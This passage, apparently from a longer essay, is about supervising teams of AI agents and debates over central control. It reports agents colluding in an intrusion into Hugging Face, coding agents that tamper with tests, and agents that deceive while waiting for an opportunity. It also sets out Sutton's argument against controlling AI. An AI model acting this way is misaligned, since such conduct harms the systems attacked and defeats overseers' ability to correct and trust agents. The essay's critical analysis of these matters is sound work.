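The proposal would give people more control over why the team acts, and the system more control over how. The second ring is at level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the machine waits for approval, and the third is at level 7 or above. Nobody has tested the proposal, and Dochkina describes it as a theoretical model.

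The three rings are a sensible starting point because they reserve human attention for a few important decisions. But moral questions also arise in the third ring. Deciding how to move a pallet, for example, can include deciding whether to send a forklift close behind a person. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that set up their own message board were likewise changing how they coordinated, which they might have been free to do without asking under the three rings. The third ring would need its own limits, and somebody would have to check that the agents kept to them.

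### When agents don't know who is in charge

A team can also have an orchestrator that its members don't know about. Many products work roughly like this, with a coordinating program that edits or redistributes messages in the background. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared this arrangement with a visible leader and with a team of equals in 365 runs, each with five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hidden orchestrator's changes reached the other agents as a notice that "Team policy has been updated".

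In the first part, the agents lived in an imaginary shared residence where an automated manager made increasingly abusive demands and finally told them to expel someone into the cold. They could speak publicly or write private thoughts. Fukui scored each team on a "dissociation index", which rose with the share of private writing and the number of words associated with protecting others, and fell with the number of sexual words. When the agents also had detailed ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than teams with a visible leader.

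Fukui acknowledges that the "dissociation" index only counts actions and keywords, though its name suggests a disturbed mind. The clearest difference was in private writing, which made up 44 per cent of hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 22 per cent for visible leaders and 11 per cent for agents working under a hidden orchestrator. The instructions are a simpler explanation for this than a disturbed mind. Hidden orchestrators were told to work behind the scenes and that the other agents didn't know they existed, so they would naturally say less in public.

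In the second part, the same kinds of team reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. They found at least one error in all 125 runs and nearly always found all three, whoever was in charge. Fukui treats this as a warning that tests of output can miss internal problems, but it could equally mean that the teams had no such problems. The task was too easy to show which explanation is right, because teams got nearly full marks under every arrangement.

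The study is weak evidence that hidden orchestrators harm a team, because it used one main model and Fukui registered the plan after collecting the data for the first part, though before analysing it. A better reason to make orchestrators visible is that if one rewrites messages without leaving a trace, a person who investigates a bad decision may blame the wrong agent. This reason doesn't depend on the agents' inner states.

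### How OpenAI organised 10,000 agents

All these teams are much smaller than the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had 10,000 agents according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It then set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. They solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

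People chose the problems and a program checked the answer, but how the agents divided up the work in between is much less clear. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, a Chinese trade-press article, describes some agents searching for suitable flow patterns, others trying ranges of parameters or proving small intermediate results, and others working out why an approach had failed. This account is the reporter's reconstruction, and the article mixes it with rumours. The article also doesn't establish whether an orchestrator assigned these jobs or the agents chose them, so the run can't be used as evidence that either design is better.

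OpenAI's search for a proof with 10,000 agents does show a kind of work for which a very large team makes sense. A search needs only one success, whereas a single failure ruined the ten-subtask job. If each of 10,000 agents had a one in 2,000 chance of finding a proof, working independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99 per cent, even though nearly all of them would fail. The real agents probably shared results, so this is only an illustration. OpenAI was also free to use far more computing power on 10,000 agents than on one, a difference that Kim and colleagues deliberately ruled out.

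A search like this requires a reliable way to recognise the one success among thousands of failures. If the only checker had been another copy of the model, it might have accepted a proof with a subtle gap that both copies missed. Lean doesn't share the model's mistakes, so the correlation in Banu's formula is close to zero, and so is the chance that Lean will accept an invalid step. That made it safe to leave the search almost entirely to the agents.

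Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a given statement. Someone still has to check that the statement is the right one, because an agent could pass Lean's check by quietly changing the problem. Leiphone reports that OpenAI used a second tool, Comparator, to guard against this. Most jobs companies give to agents, such as writing a market report or dealing with a complaint, have no equivalent of either tool.

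## The objection that no supervisor can know enough

Where no tool like Lean can check the work, a supervisor must judge it from their own knowledge of the job. Several writers have argued that no supervisor can know enough to do this well. The argument predates teams of AI agents, and its best-known version is about governments.

### Facts that never reach the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that everyone in an economy makes plans, and that the dispute is over who should do the planning. He compared one authority planning for everybody with many people planning separately, and thought the answer depended on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flats are free this week. Hayek granted that a committee of experts may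 be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, but no committee has this local knowledge.

Collecting statistics doesn't solve the problem, because a total combines things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. For example, a planner can't tell from a national count of idle machines that the nearest one needs a new belt.

People on the spot have the opposite problem, because they know little about what is happening elsewhere. They get the information they need from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, so users economise or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Thousands of people adjust, although nobody gives an order and hardly anyone knows the cause.

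The urgency tags in Alboraei and colleagues' small warehouse work a little like prices, because they let a robot respond to a customer's need without knowing anything about the customer. But an operator sets each tag's number, which stays the same however many robots are heading for that carrier. If the robots had to bid for carriers, a rising price would send some of them elsewhere, which might reduce the crowding.

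The argument applies less clearly to software. Hayek was responding to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended market socialism. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who have long argued that computers make detailed planning feasible, later replied directly to Hayek. Agents strengthen their case in one respect, because an agent can send its entire record to the centre with almost no effort, which no shipper could do. But somebody still has to digest the records, and people soon run out of time for that. The nearest robot is also still the first to detect facts about the physical world, such as a wet floor in aisle six.

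Hayek's argument is therefore strongest against a supervisor who assigns every task, and much weaker against one who only sets limits. Markets themselves depend on supervisors who set limits. They need laws on property, contracts and fraud, and courts to enforce them, because the price of tin is not much use if sellers can deliver lead and keep the money. A judge can rule on such a case without knowing how much tin the country needs.

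Hayek himself concluded that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". He also accepted that others could use a person's local knowledge if that person actively cooperated in the decision. That leaves room for a supervisor who deals only with exceptions. For example, the robots choose their own routes and call a person when they find a drum with an unreadable label.

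The arrangement's weak point is its reliance on the robot to recognise the exception. If the robot misreads the label with complete confidence, it will not report the drum. It is safer to define at least some exceptions by things the supervisor can check independently, such as the shelf a drum came from or the size of a payment.

Prices also leave out information that matters morally. Hayek thought it significant that users of tin don't need to know why it has become scarce, and he was right that they can save tin without knowing. But suppose tin becomes cheaper because a mine has started using forced labour. Buyers who look only at the price will respond as they would if the mine had found a richer seam. To judge whether the purchase is morally acceptable, they need to know about the forced labour. Hayek's argument gives a good reason to let people and agents act on local facts, but not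 to expect that their actions will be acceptable to everyone affected.

### A thousand disturbances and three responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby defined a limit on what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses, which he called the *law of requisite variety*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system close to a desired state despite disturbances. The law assumes that if the regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains.

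Suppose a team of agents can run into 1,000 distinct disturbances, and its supervisor can approve, refuse or ask. Three responses can't cover 1,000 disturbances with 333 or fewer each, so the supervisor must use at least one response for 334 or more. Under Ashby's condition, those 334 disturbances lead to 334 different outcomes. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

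To guarantee a single outcome, the supervisor would need 1,000 responses.

The usual version of the law measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the outcomes. K is *buffering*, the variety that a system absorbs without an active response, such as when thick walls even out the temperature of a house. With no buffering, the example gives 9.97 − 1.58 = 8.38 bits, which again corresponds to just over 333 outcomes.

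Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, relates the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The theorem limits how much error a person can remove from a garbled message by sending corrections over a second line. If the line carries 1.58 bits for each event, it can remove at most 1.58 bits of error per event. The same limit applies to a supervisor with three buttons, because a choice among three options carries at most 1.58 bits.

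The arithmetic is correct, but a supervisor often doesn't need to meet that standard. A warehouse robot can go wrong in a thousand ways, and in most of them, stopping it leaves it standing still. It may stop in different places, so the outcomes are still distinct, but the manager may not mind which one occurs. If *a* of the outcomes are acceptable, the law requires only 1,000/*a* responses, so three can be enough if at least 334 outcomes are acceptable.

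Principia Cybernetica Web also rejects a popular version of the law that ignores buffering and always requires a regulator to have as much variety as its disturbances. A bacterium is a counterexample. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing how often it moves at random, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

Supervisors can also respond more than once. If an agent makes a new proposal after each response, seven rounds allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences of responses, enough to treat all 1,000 disturbances differently, while six rounds allow only 729. Asking a question gives the supervisor even more options, because it can follow the question with detailed instructions. But all this takes time, and a tank that is about to overflow would do so before seven rounds were finished.

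It also helps if the agents handle most disturbances themselves. If only 12 kinds reach the supervisor, the minimum number of outcomes falls from 334 to 4.

Knowing when to respond is a harder problem. One stop command can handle many faults, but only if the supervisor can tell that something is wrong. An agent copying customer records to the wrong folder may look just like an agent doing its job. If the supervisor's only information is a light that shows "normal" or "abnormal", they can respond in at most two ways, however many buttons they have. Ashby's law therefore supports giving supervisors better information at least as much as giving them more controls.

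The same limit applies to groups without a supervisor, so the law does not favour them. Fifty agents with three responses each have 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible combinations if they act independently, but only three if they all copy the majority.

### A formal case for delegation

The argument about adaptation is more abstract. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) argues that they are, meaning that they need less data and energy to adapt. He describes a system as a *stack* of layers, each of which is the behaviour of the layer below. Cells make up organs and organs make up an organism, much as software runs on hardware. *Delegation* is how far down the stack the system can adapt.

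Delegating control is different from dividing up work. A company can run one program on fifty processors without giving any of them control. A processor removed from the group won't keep pursuing the goal, whereas a cell pursues goals of its own. In most AI systems, only the upper layers learn, while the hardware and its instruction set stay fixed.

Bennett's main theorem, the *Law of the Stack*, depends on a way of counting options. Each layer has a finite *vocabulary* of conditions that can be true or false. A *statement* is any set of these conditions that can all be true together, and a *policy* is a statement the system commits to. The *completions* of a policy are all the statements that contain it, including the policy itself. The more completions a policy has, the *weaker* it is. In this theory, weaker policies are better because they leave the system more options.

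Suppose a robot's lowest layer has three conditions, "lights on", "moving slowly" and "arm raised", which can occur in any combination. The policy "lights on" has four completions, since the robot may add either of the other conditions, both or neither. The policy "lights on and moving slowly" has only two.

Each completion then supplies a term for the vocabulary of the next layer up. Under the first policy, that layer has up to four terms and can form up to 2⁴ = 16 statements, counting the empty one. Under the second, it has at most two terms and can form at most four statements. A stricter policy in the layer below therefore reduces the number of statements the layer above can form.

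To turn this into a limit on adaptability, Bennett defines a *task* as a set of inputs together with the outputs that count as correct. A policy is correct if, given those inputs, it allows exactly those outputs. The task's *utility* is the number of completions of its weakest correct policy, minus the number of correct outputs. The theorem is

utility above + number of correct outputs above ≤ 2^(completions of the policy below)

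By definition, the left side equals the number of completions of the upper layer's weakest correct policy. Each completion is a statement in that layer's vocabulary, and a vocabulary of n terms allows at most 2ⁿ statements. The upper layer's vocabulary can't have more terms than the lower policy has completions, which gives the right side. The proof assumes that the vocabularies are finite and that the upper layer has at least one correct policy.

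The proof is valid, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Bennett draws. He writes that increasing utility requires at least a weaker policy at the level below. The inequality implies this only when the system has already reached the limit, and the limit can be enormous. If the lower policy has 100 completions, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If a supervisor forbids half of those completions, the limit is still about 10¹⁵, which may be far more than the system could ever use.

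The count also includes equivalent statements as separate options. The robot's 16 statements describe only five different sets of states. For example, adding the term "lights on" to "lights on and moving slowly" changes nothing.

Bennett's practical examples are a drone swarm that fails when it loses its leader and soldiers who depart from detailed orders to achieve what their commander intended. He presents them as aids to intuition rather than proof. He limits his conclusion to the usual kinds of AI system and proposes experiments that would vary which layers can adapt.

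### Rules that split a team

Bennett's account of *over-constraint* bears more directly on supervision. A group can act together only if at least one policy is open to all its members, and rules imposed from above can remove the last such policy.

Suppose two agents need a common channel to coordinate. One can use email, chat or a shared folder, and the other can use chat, the shared folder or the telephone. A security rule then bars the first agent from the folder and the second from chat. Each agent still has two channels, but they no longer share one. Testing the rule on each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

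Members of such a group may carry on separately and pursue their own ends. Bennett compares this to cancer, but only as an analogy. The comparison is a fair argument against piling up rules. He adds that people tend to solve problems by adding a rule even when removing one would work.

He still recommends some constraints, since a system without any would lack coordination, but he advises using the weakest ones that achieve the purpose. He acknowledges that deciding which constraints are strictly necessary involves a value judgement. For systems that combine living and artificial parts, he recommends setting some constraints, observing what the group does, tightening or loosening them, and repeating. Anyone who follows this advice is supervising the group, much as the controller in organic computing does when it changes the settings of self-organising parts.

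The theorem also provides no evidence that an adaptable system will have good goals. It concerns the number of options a system keeps open, not how the system will use them. An output counts as correct if it suits the task, whatever the task is, so a burglar who can adapt to any lock would do very well by this measure.

The same gap appears when Bennett connects his theory to the *free energy principle*, which describes organisms as minimising a quantity related to surprise. He assumes that every future in which the organism remains viable is equally acceptable. If there are 1,024 such futures and a policy keeps 256 of them open, the policy's free energy is log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 256, or 2 bits. So the best policy keeps as many of these futures open as possible. But people want to supervise AI systems because some futures in which the system does well are bad for everyone else.

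Bennett points out that a hammer is both a weapon and a paperweight, and that a weaker policy "serves more masters". An adaptable system can likewise be used for more purposes, including harmful ones. Restraint often means giving up options that Bennett's theory counts as advantages.

### What designers know and what supervisors decide

Two influential arguments in AI concern what designers know. Brooks made one in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which turned the approach behind his layered robot into a general case against central models. Jordanous (2020) recounts that he wanted to remove explicit representations from his robots and stop testing them in specially prepared environments. He thought the way intelligence had evolved should guide designers instead.

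A robot that acts on a central model can fail when the world changes faster than the model is updated, or when the robot meets something the designer left out of it. A control layer that responds directly to sensors avoids both problems, at least for simple behaviour. This is a good reason not to pass every perception and action through one program.

Brooks's argument that no supervisor can know enough is a weak reason to omit a stop command. The module that halts his 1986 robot is in effect a very small supervisor. It has no model of the room and no information about where the robot is going, but it can still stop the robot when something is directly ahead. The argument is a greater problem for supervisors that have to predict what will happen. For example, the program that tests new targets for a distillation plant by simulating the next 30 minutes is only as reliable as its simulation.

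The other argument comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods exploiting computing power eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing gets cheaper so quickly that general methods overtake hand-built ones in slightly more time than a typical project takes. In chess, for instance, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

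Sutton's second lesson, quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, is that the contents of minds are so complex that designers should stop trying to build them in and should instead build only the methods that can discover them. Language models have since strongly supported this view.

Both of these arguments are about where abilities come from. Two rules that a shop owner might give an agent show how far Sutton's also applies to supervision. "Ask me before you pay anyone more than £500" states what the owner wants. It isn't a theory about how to do something well, so more computing power can't show that it's mistaken in the way that it exposed the weakness of hand-built chess programs. "Treat an email as fraudulent if it contains any of these twelve phrases" is such a theory, and a system that had learned from millions of emails would probably do better.

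Sutton's lesson therefore suggests that learned systems will take over much of the work of detecting problems. Anthropic's test of human reviewers showed that people are not hard to outperform at this. But a learned detector that can block an action is still a supervisor, and somebody has to choose what it should block.

Hand-written rules also remain better for some jobs. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service tests, a program that applied written rules blocked as many forbidden tasks as a language model judging the same calls, and it interfered much less with legitimate work. When people can state a limit exactly, a supervising program doesn't need to learn it.

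The lesson is more of a problem for designers who give each agent in a team a fixed role, because they build in their own ideas about how to divide the work. Sutton has separately argued for decentralised cooperation, but that argument concerns who should hold power, and *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't depend on it.

### Goals that nobody can set directly

Even a designer who knows exactly what an AI system should want may have no way to make it want that. *Emergence and Control* (meanderingmoose, 2020) compares this to controlling a whirlpool. Anyone can create a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river, but keeping it exactly three centimetres wide is much harder, because its width depends on interactions between the rock's shape, the water's depth and the current's speed. Similarly, designers can set up a network and a rule for changing its connections without understanding the intelligence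 that results.

The essay's example from AI is a network that learns to recognise cats. Its programmer can't simply delete one breed, because nobody knows how the network represents that breed. The programmer can only label pictures of the breed "not a cat" and train the network on them. By the same reasoning, nobody could write "do no harm to humans" directly into a learning system, because its internal concepts would be hard to find and would keep changing. meanderingmoose concludes that people will have to influence such systems indirectly, through rewards and punishments, as the law influences people.

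Some of this now looks too pessimistic. Kim, Lai and colleagues improved a language model's arithmetic by strengthening one pattern of activity inside it. Developers can also tell a language model how to behave in ordinary language, as Zhang and colleagues did with the agents in their simulated community. Neither method gives reliable control, and the weaker model that Xiao and colleagues tested often broke written rules it had been given.

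The essay also claims that partial control is as difficult as total control, because every part of the whirlpool's behaviour affects the rest. That may be true of fixing its width. But a person can keep swimmers out of the whirlpool by putting up a fence, or get rid of it by taking away the rock, without a mathematical model. meanderingmoose accepts that external barriers are possible but objects that they give only inexact control. For many purposes, that is enough. A bank that limits an agent to payments of £500 knows the most that a single payment can cost, even without knowing what the agent will buy.

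If designers can't set a system's goals directly, they have more reason to keep control of what it can do. The legal system, which the essay uses as its model of indirect control, includes many supervisors, such as judges, inspectors and licensing boards. It also relies heavily on deterrence, which may not work well on AI agents. A fine can deter a company that expects to be in business next year and wants to keep its money, but a penalty imposed next week makes no difference to an agent that runs for twenty minutes. The developer can use the incident to train the next version, but the agent's supervisor has to rely mainly on refusing the action or removing the agent's access before it does damage.

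## The case for decentralised cooperation in place of central control

A supervisor who can refuse an agent's actions and cut off its access has power over it, and some people think nobody should hold such power over AI as a whole. They would object even if the supervisor knew everything relevant. Sutton, the best known of them, made the case in several talks in 2025, after winning the Turing Award.

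### Controlling AI and controlling people

Sutton wants *decentralised cooperation*, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He contrasted this with "centralized control" in a May 2025 talk in Edmonton, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, his examples of central control included letters calling for a pause in AI development, attempts to align AI with people's goals, and limits on computing power. He compared these to tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech. He called the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people "eerily similar", and thought fear was behind both.

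Sutton's model of cooperation is an economy. He said in Shanghai in September 2025 that people with different goals and abilities work together in economies, and that AI agents could coexist just as peacefully, according to the Shanghai government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Hayek also admired markets, but he objected to central planning because planners know too little, whereas Sutton objects to the control itself.

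Arguments for controlling AI agents can resemble arguments for tariffs and censorship without being equally weak. Their strength depends largely on how much harm an uncontrolled agent could do, since fear is a good reason to lock up explosives but a poor reason to ban a pamphlet. Another difference is that tariffs and censorship restrict people, who have rights, while a spending limit on a shop's purchasing agent restricts the shop's own software. The comparison assumes that the software has interests the limit could harm.

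Sutton's examples also differ in how centralised the control is. A limit on the world's computing power needs an authority over many companies. An owner who makes an agent ask before paying more than £500 has authority over only that agent, and each agent could have a different owner. So someone could accept all of Sutton's arguments against central control and still want every agent to have a supervisor.

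### Citizens or tools

Sutton had gone further in a 2023 debate with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, chaired by Gillian Hadfield, then director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes the debate. Sutton asked whether people should always treat AI systems as tools, or sometimes more like citizens. He thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

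He did not want this freedom for every system, and gave self-driving cars as an exception, presumably because a car can kill someone. But an agent that orders a hospital's insulin can kill someone too, so the exception may cover much of the work that companies want agents to do.

Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of this. He thought people who fear AI too often equate intelligence with dominance, and said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton replied that he too wanted to get away from dominance.

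The historical claim is true only if "exterminating" a species means killing it off on purpose. People hunted the moa and the great auk to extinction, and have wiped out many other species by clearing land, usually without wishing them harm. Many people who worry about powerful AI expect that kind of indifference rather than hatred, so the lack of deliberate exterminations isn't very reassuring.

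### The power to stop everyone else's agents

Sutton's other argument, which doesn't depend on what AI systems are owed, is that central authorities might "take too much power and abuse it". He gave this warning in Singapore in June 2025, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He thought that even if the authorities didn't become authoritarian, they might slow everything down.

A supervisor who can stop dangerous agents can usually stop harmless ones too, and that power becomes more valuable as agents do more of a country's work. Suppose newspapers, law firms and political parties all rely on agents, and one agency can switch off any of them. A government that controlled the agency could suspend an opponent's agents two weeks before an election and claim to be investigating a safety problem. By the time a court had looked at the evidence, the election would be over. It doesn't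 help much if the officials who set up the agency are honest, because their successors may not be.

This is a good argument against giving one body an unlimited power to stop agents, but a weaker one against giving it a narrow power. The supervisors that Ramadge and Wonham described can forbid events but can't make them happen, so a government with only that power could silence a newspaper's agents but not make them write propaganda. The law could also require the agency to publish its reasons, and make every suspension lapse after three days unless a judge renewed it.

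Someone still holds power when there is no public supervisor. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. Jang, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, sympathetically describes the view that AI will consist of many systems, but concedes that one dominant system remains possible, partly because a few companies hold so much of the computing power. Voters can't remove a platform's board the way they can remove a government that abuses its control of agents.

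Sutton has tried to decentralise power. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, gives away all its results so that no country can control them. That spreads knowledge but not computing power. His newer venture, Oak Lab, might do more to address the lack of computing power. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the lab hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. If it succeeds, almost anyone could run a capable agent, and supervising them all would be much harder.

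### Many overseers instead of one

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, that the common picture of a single, godlike machine mind is almost certainly wrong. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as larger groups of primates, language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

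For AI, they rely partly on the study of debates inside reasoning models. They say the conversational structure of these debates accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. This claim goes beyond what the study's test on one small model showed.

Their proposal doesn't depend on that claim. Developers commonly align a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment* instead. A court functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents would likewise work in roles with rules attached, and people would fill some of these roles. Governments would run AI systems to check the systems used by companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI, for example, might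 audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

With a central supervisor, one agency would have the power to withdraw that algorithm if it rejected too many applicants over 50. With only voluntary cooperation, the rejected applicants could only go to another employer, which doesn't help if the others use the same algorithm. With institutional alignment, the labour department would audit the company, and a court could review the department's actions.

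Evans and colleagues would mostly redistribute supervision. They want to build "conflict and oversight into the institutional architecture", and say that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. They also want systems designed to produce useful disagreement among agents. Their scheme divides power among bodies that watch each other, whereas Dochkina's three rings of authority divide it by type of decision.

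They don't say what the labour department's AI could do after finding discrimination. If it could only publish a report, nobody would have to stop using the algorithm. If it could suspend the algorithm, it would be a supervisor, and the worry about abuse would also apply to it, though less strongly because a court could overrule it.

The scheme also needs auditors that fail independently, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. It therefore matters more than Evans and colleagues suggest which agent fills each role. If the judge, both lawyers and the jury in a court were copies of one model, they would have very little independence from one another, even though every role was filled.

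Speed is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* points out that people designed today's institutions on the assumption that human-speed oversight is enough. Where agents are faster or cheaper, the team expects some institutions to end up with no people in them.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, think that general AI may arrive as a society of agents, which people will have to learn to orchestrate and govern. They add that performance doesn't depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a group fills a role. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, accepts this for the quality of the work but not for accountability. He argues that a named person has to own the system, whoever or whatever fills the role. That seems right, and it is compatible with the rest of the proposal.

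### Cooperation between unequal partners

Decentralised cooperation has worked for people. *Cooperation Is Emergent* (Henry, 2026) cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The villagers and irrigators managed shared resources for centuries without a central authority, but they still enforced rules by policing each other. A farmer who took too much water had to face the neighbours and couldn't easily relocate.

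The neighbours could also do the farmer some harm in return. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much depends on this. In Axelrod's version, two players who both defect get 1 point each per round, so cheating is costly if it ends the cooperation. Suppose one player is powerful enough to get *d* points per round after cooperation has broken down. Cheating a tit-for-tat player and defecting from then on gives the powerful player 5 points at first and *d* in every later round, compared with 3 in every round for cooperating. If *w* is the probability that another round follows, cooperating does at least as well only when

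w ≥ 2 / (5 − d)

When *d* is 1, this gives the earlier result that *w* must be at least 1/2. The minimum rises to 2/3 when *d* is 2 and to 4/5 when *d* is 2.5. Once *d* reaches 3, cooperation is never worthwhile, however often the players expect to meet.

Thomas Hobbes thought that people are roughly equal in this respect, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Sutton's comparison with an economy relies on a similar assumption about AI. The assumption is reasonable for agents that depend on people for money, electricity and permission. But an agent's *d* may rise as it becomes able to do more without anyone's help, and it may then stop benefiting from cooperation.

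### Boats that ignore the warning

Even in a group of equals, members who behave well can lose out to those who don't. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear over the radio that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with a catch, and next time more captains may do the same. If, after each trip, one in five of the remaining restrained captains decided to carry on next time, their number would fall from 90 to 72, then 58, then 46, leaving them in the minority after three trips.

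Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face this choice in settings with no authority in charge, no fines and no reputations. They still consider it essential to train each agent well. But well-aligned agents may not behave well as a group, and they will also meet agents that other companies have trained badly or for other purposes. *on the loose* says more bluntly that nobody can impose a solution to alignment on every AI company on Earth.

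The thought experiment about the boats assumes that restraint costs money and earns none. Many customers would pay more for an agent that didn't break the law on their behalf, if only because they might be liable. How fast bad behaviour spreads would depend on how often customers find out about it.

Bariach and Law want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents meet as in the agents themselves. Sutton gave similar advice in Singapore, saying "Instead of changing the AI, we ought to change the world" so that cooperation becomes the natural thing to do. In the harbour, that would mean making it unprofitable to ignore the warning. If boats keep their catch even when fined, and a harbourmaster detects one offender in four, the fine has to be more than four times what the catch is worth. Somebody has to set that fine, watch the boats and collect the money, so Sutton's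 remedy still seems to require supervising agents' behaviour, even if nobody supervises their goals.

### Agents that learn from reward

Agents' goals also matter, because some leave little room for a bargain. In the 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton predict that agents will learn mainly from their own experience, by trying things and receiving rewards. They sketch a way to steer such agents. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the system would reward the agent according to the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. It would then use the user's satisfaction to adjust the reward and correct any misalignment.

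The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed in 2025 that such agents are coming, but argued that the sketch doesn't solve the problem of what they will want. The reward may favour something nobody intended, as when a coding agent passes its tests by tampering with them. The agent may also learn a goal that fits the reward in training but not in new situations. Counting the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't remove the first danger, because a capable agent could get a higher score by deceiving or pressuring the user. Byrnes has worked on the problem for years and says he has no good plan for it either. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* recommends against building general AI from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and search until somebody finds a much better plan for making it friendly.

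Some people who have discussed the argument are less worried. Companies have strong reasons to fix agents that cheat, since those agents do their jobs badly, and an agent might learn to value honest feedback while it is still too weak to manipulate anyone. That is plausible for cheating that people notice, but less convincing for an agent that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Such an agent would cooperate fully until its *d* reached 3, so there would be nothing to correct before then.

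Silver and Sutton's sketch also gives the user a lot of control, because a user who can adjust the reward can change the agent's goals, which is more than most supervisors can do. This is consistent with Sutton's politics only if he objects to central control and not to control by users. In Edmonton, however, he listed aligning AI with people's goals among the things he opposed.

### What people concluded from the Hugging Face incident

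In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately coordinated without being asked to, and many joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They found that the agents had pursued goals they could not have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

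The agents showed little restraint. *The Hugging Face Incident* summarises the data on 1,206 of them and reports that at least twenty asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning a person, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

Davenport concluded that governments should outlaw large swarms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a more technical conclusion, that safety in individual agents often doesn't carry over to the group. For instance, each agent may accept correction while the group does not. This supports Bariach and Law, but the incident is not a clear example of it, because each agent may already have put finishing its task ahead of staying within the rules. In that case, the group was no worse than its members, only more capable.

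Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, thinks these agents are better described as a tribe than a swarm, because they formed norms, made sacrifices for the group and thought about how others would judge them, whereas members of a swarm follow their neighbours. The agents also agreed on commands for holding or vetoing an action. If he is right, a kind of supervision emerged along with the cooperation, but nobody outside the group could use the veto.

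Others have warned against reading too much into the agents' behaviour. Baronchelli, in *AI: the swarm is here*, describes it as coordination and "not an awakening", since a group can know and do things together without any member being conscious. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, more dismissively describes agent swarms as a way of managing prompts. He later added that ordinary coding agents work this way, and that it gave a misleading impression of the attack.

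Supporters of cooperation have not given it up. In October, the announcement of a talk by Thurston and Agüera y Arcas (2026), *On Interdependence*, still called cooperation as vital to life as competition. Supporters could fairly point out that central control failed too, since OpenAI owned all the agents and had tried to keep them apart. That is a good reason not to rely on isolation alone, but it doesn't show that the agents would have behaved better with fewer restrictions.

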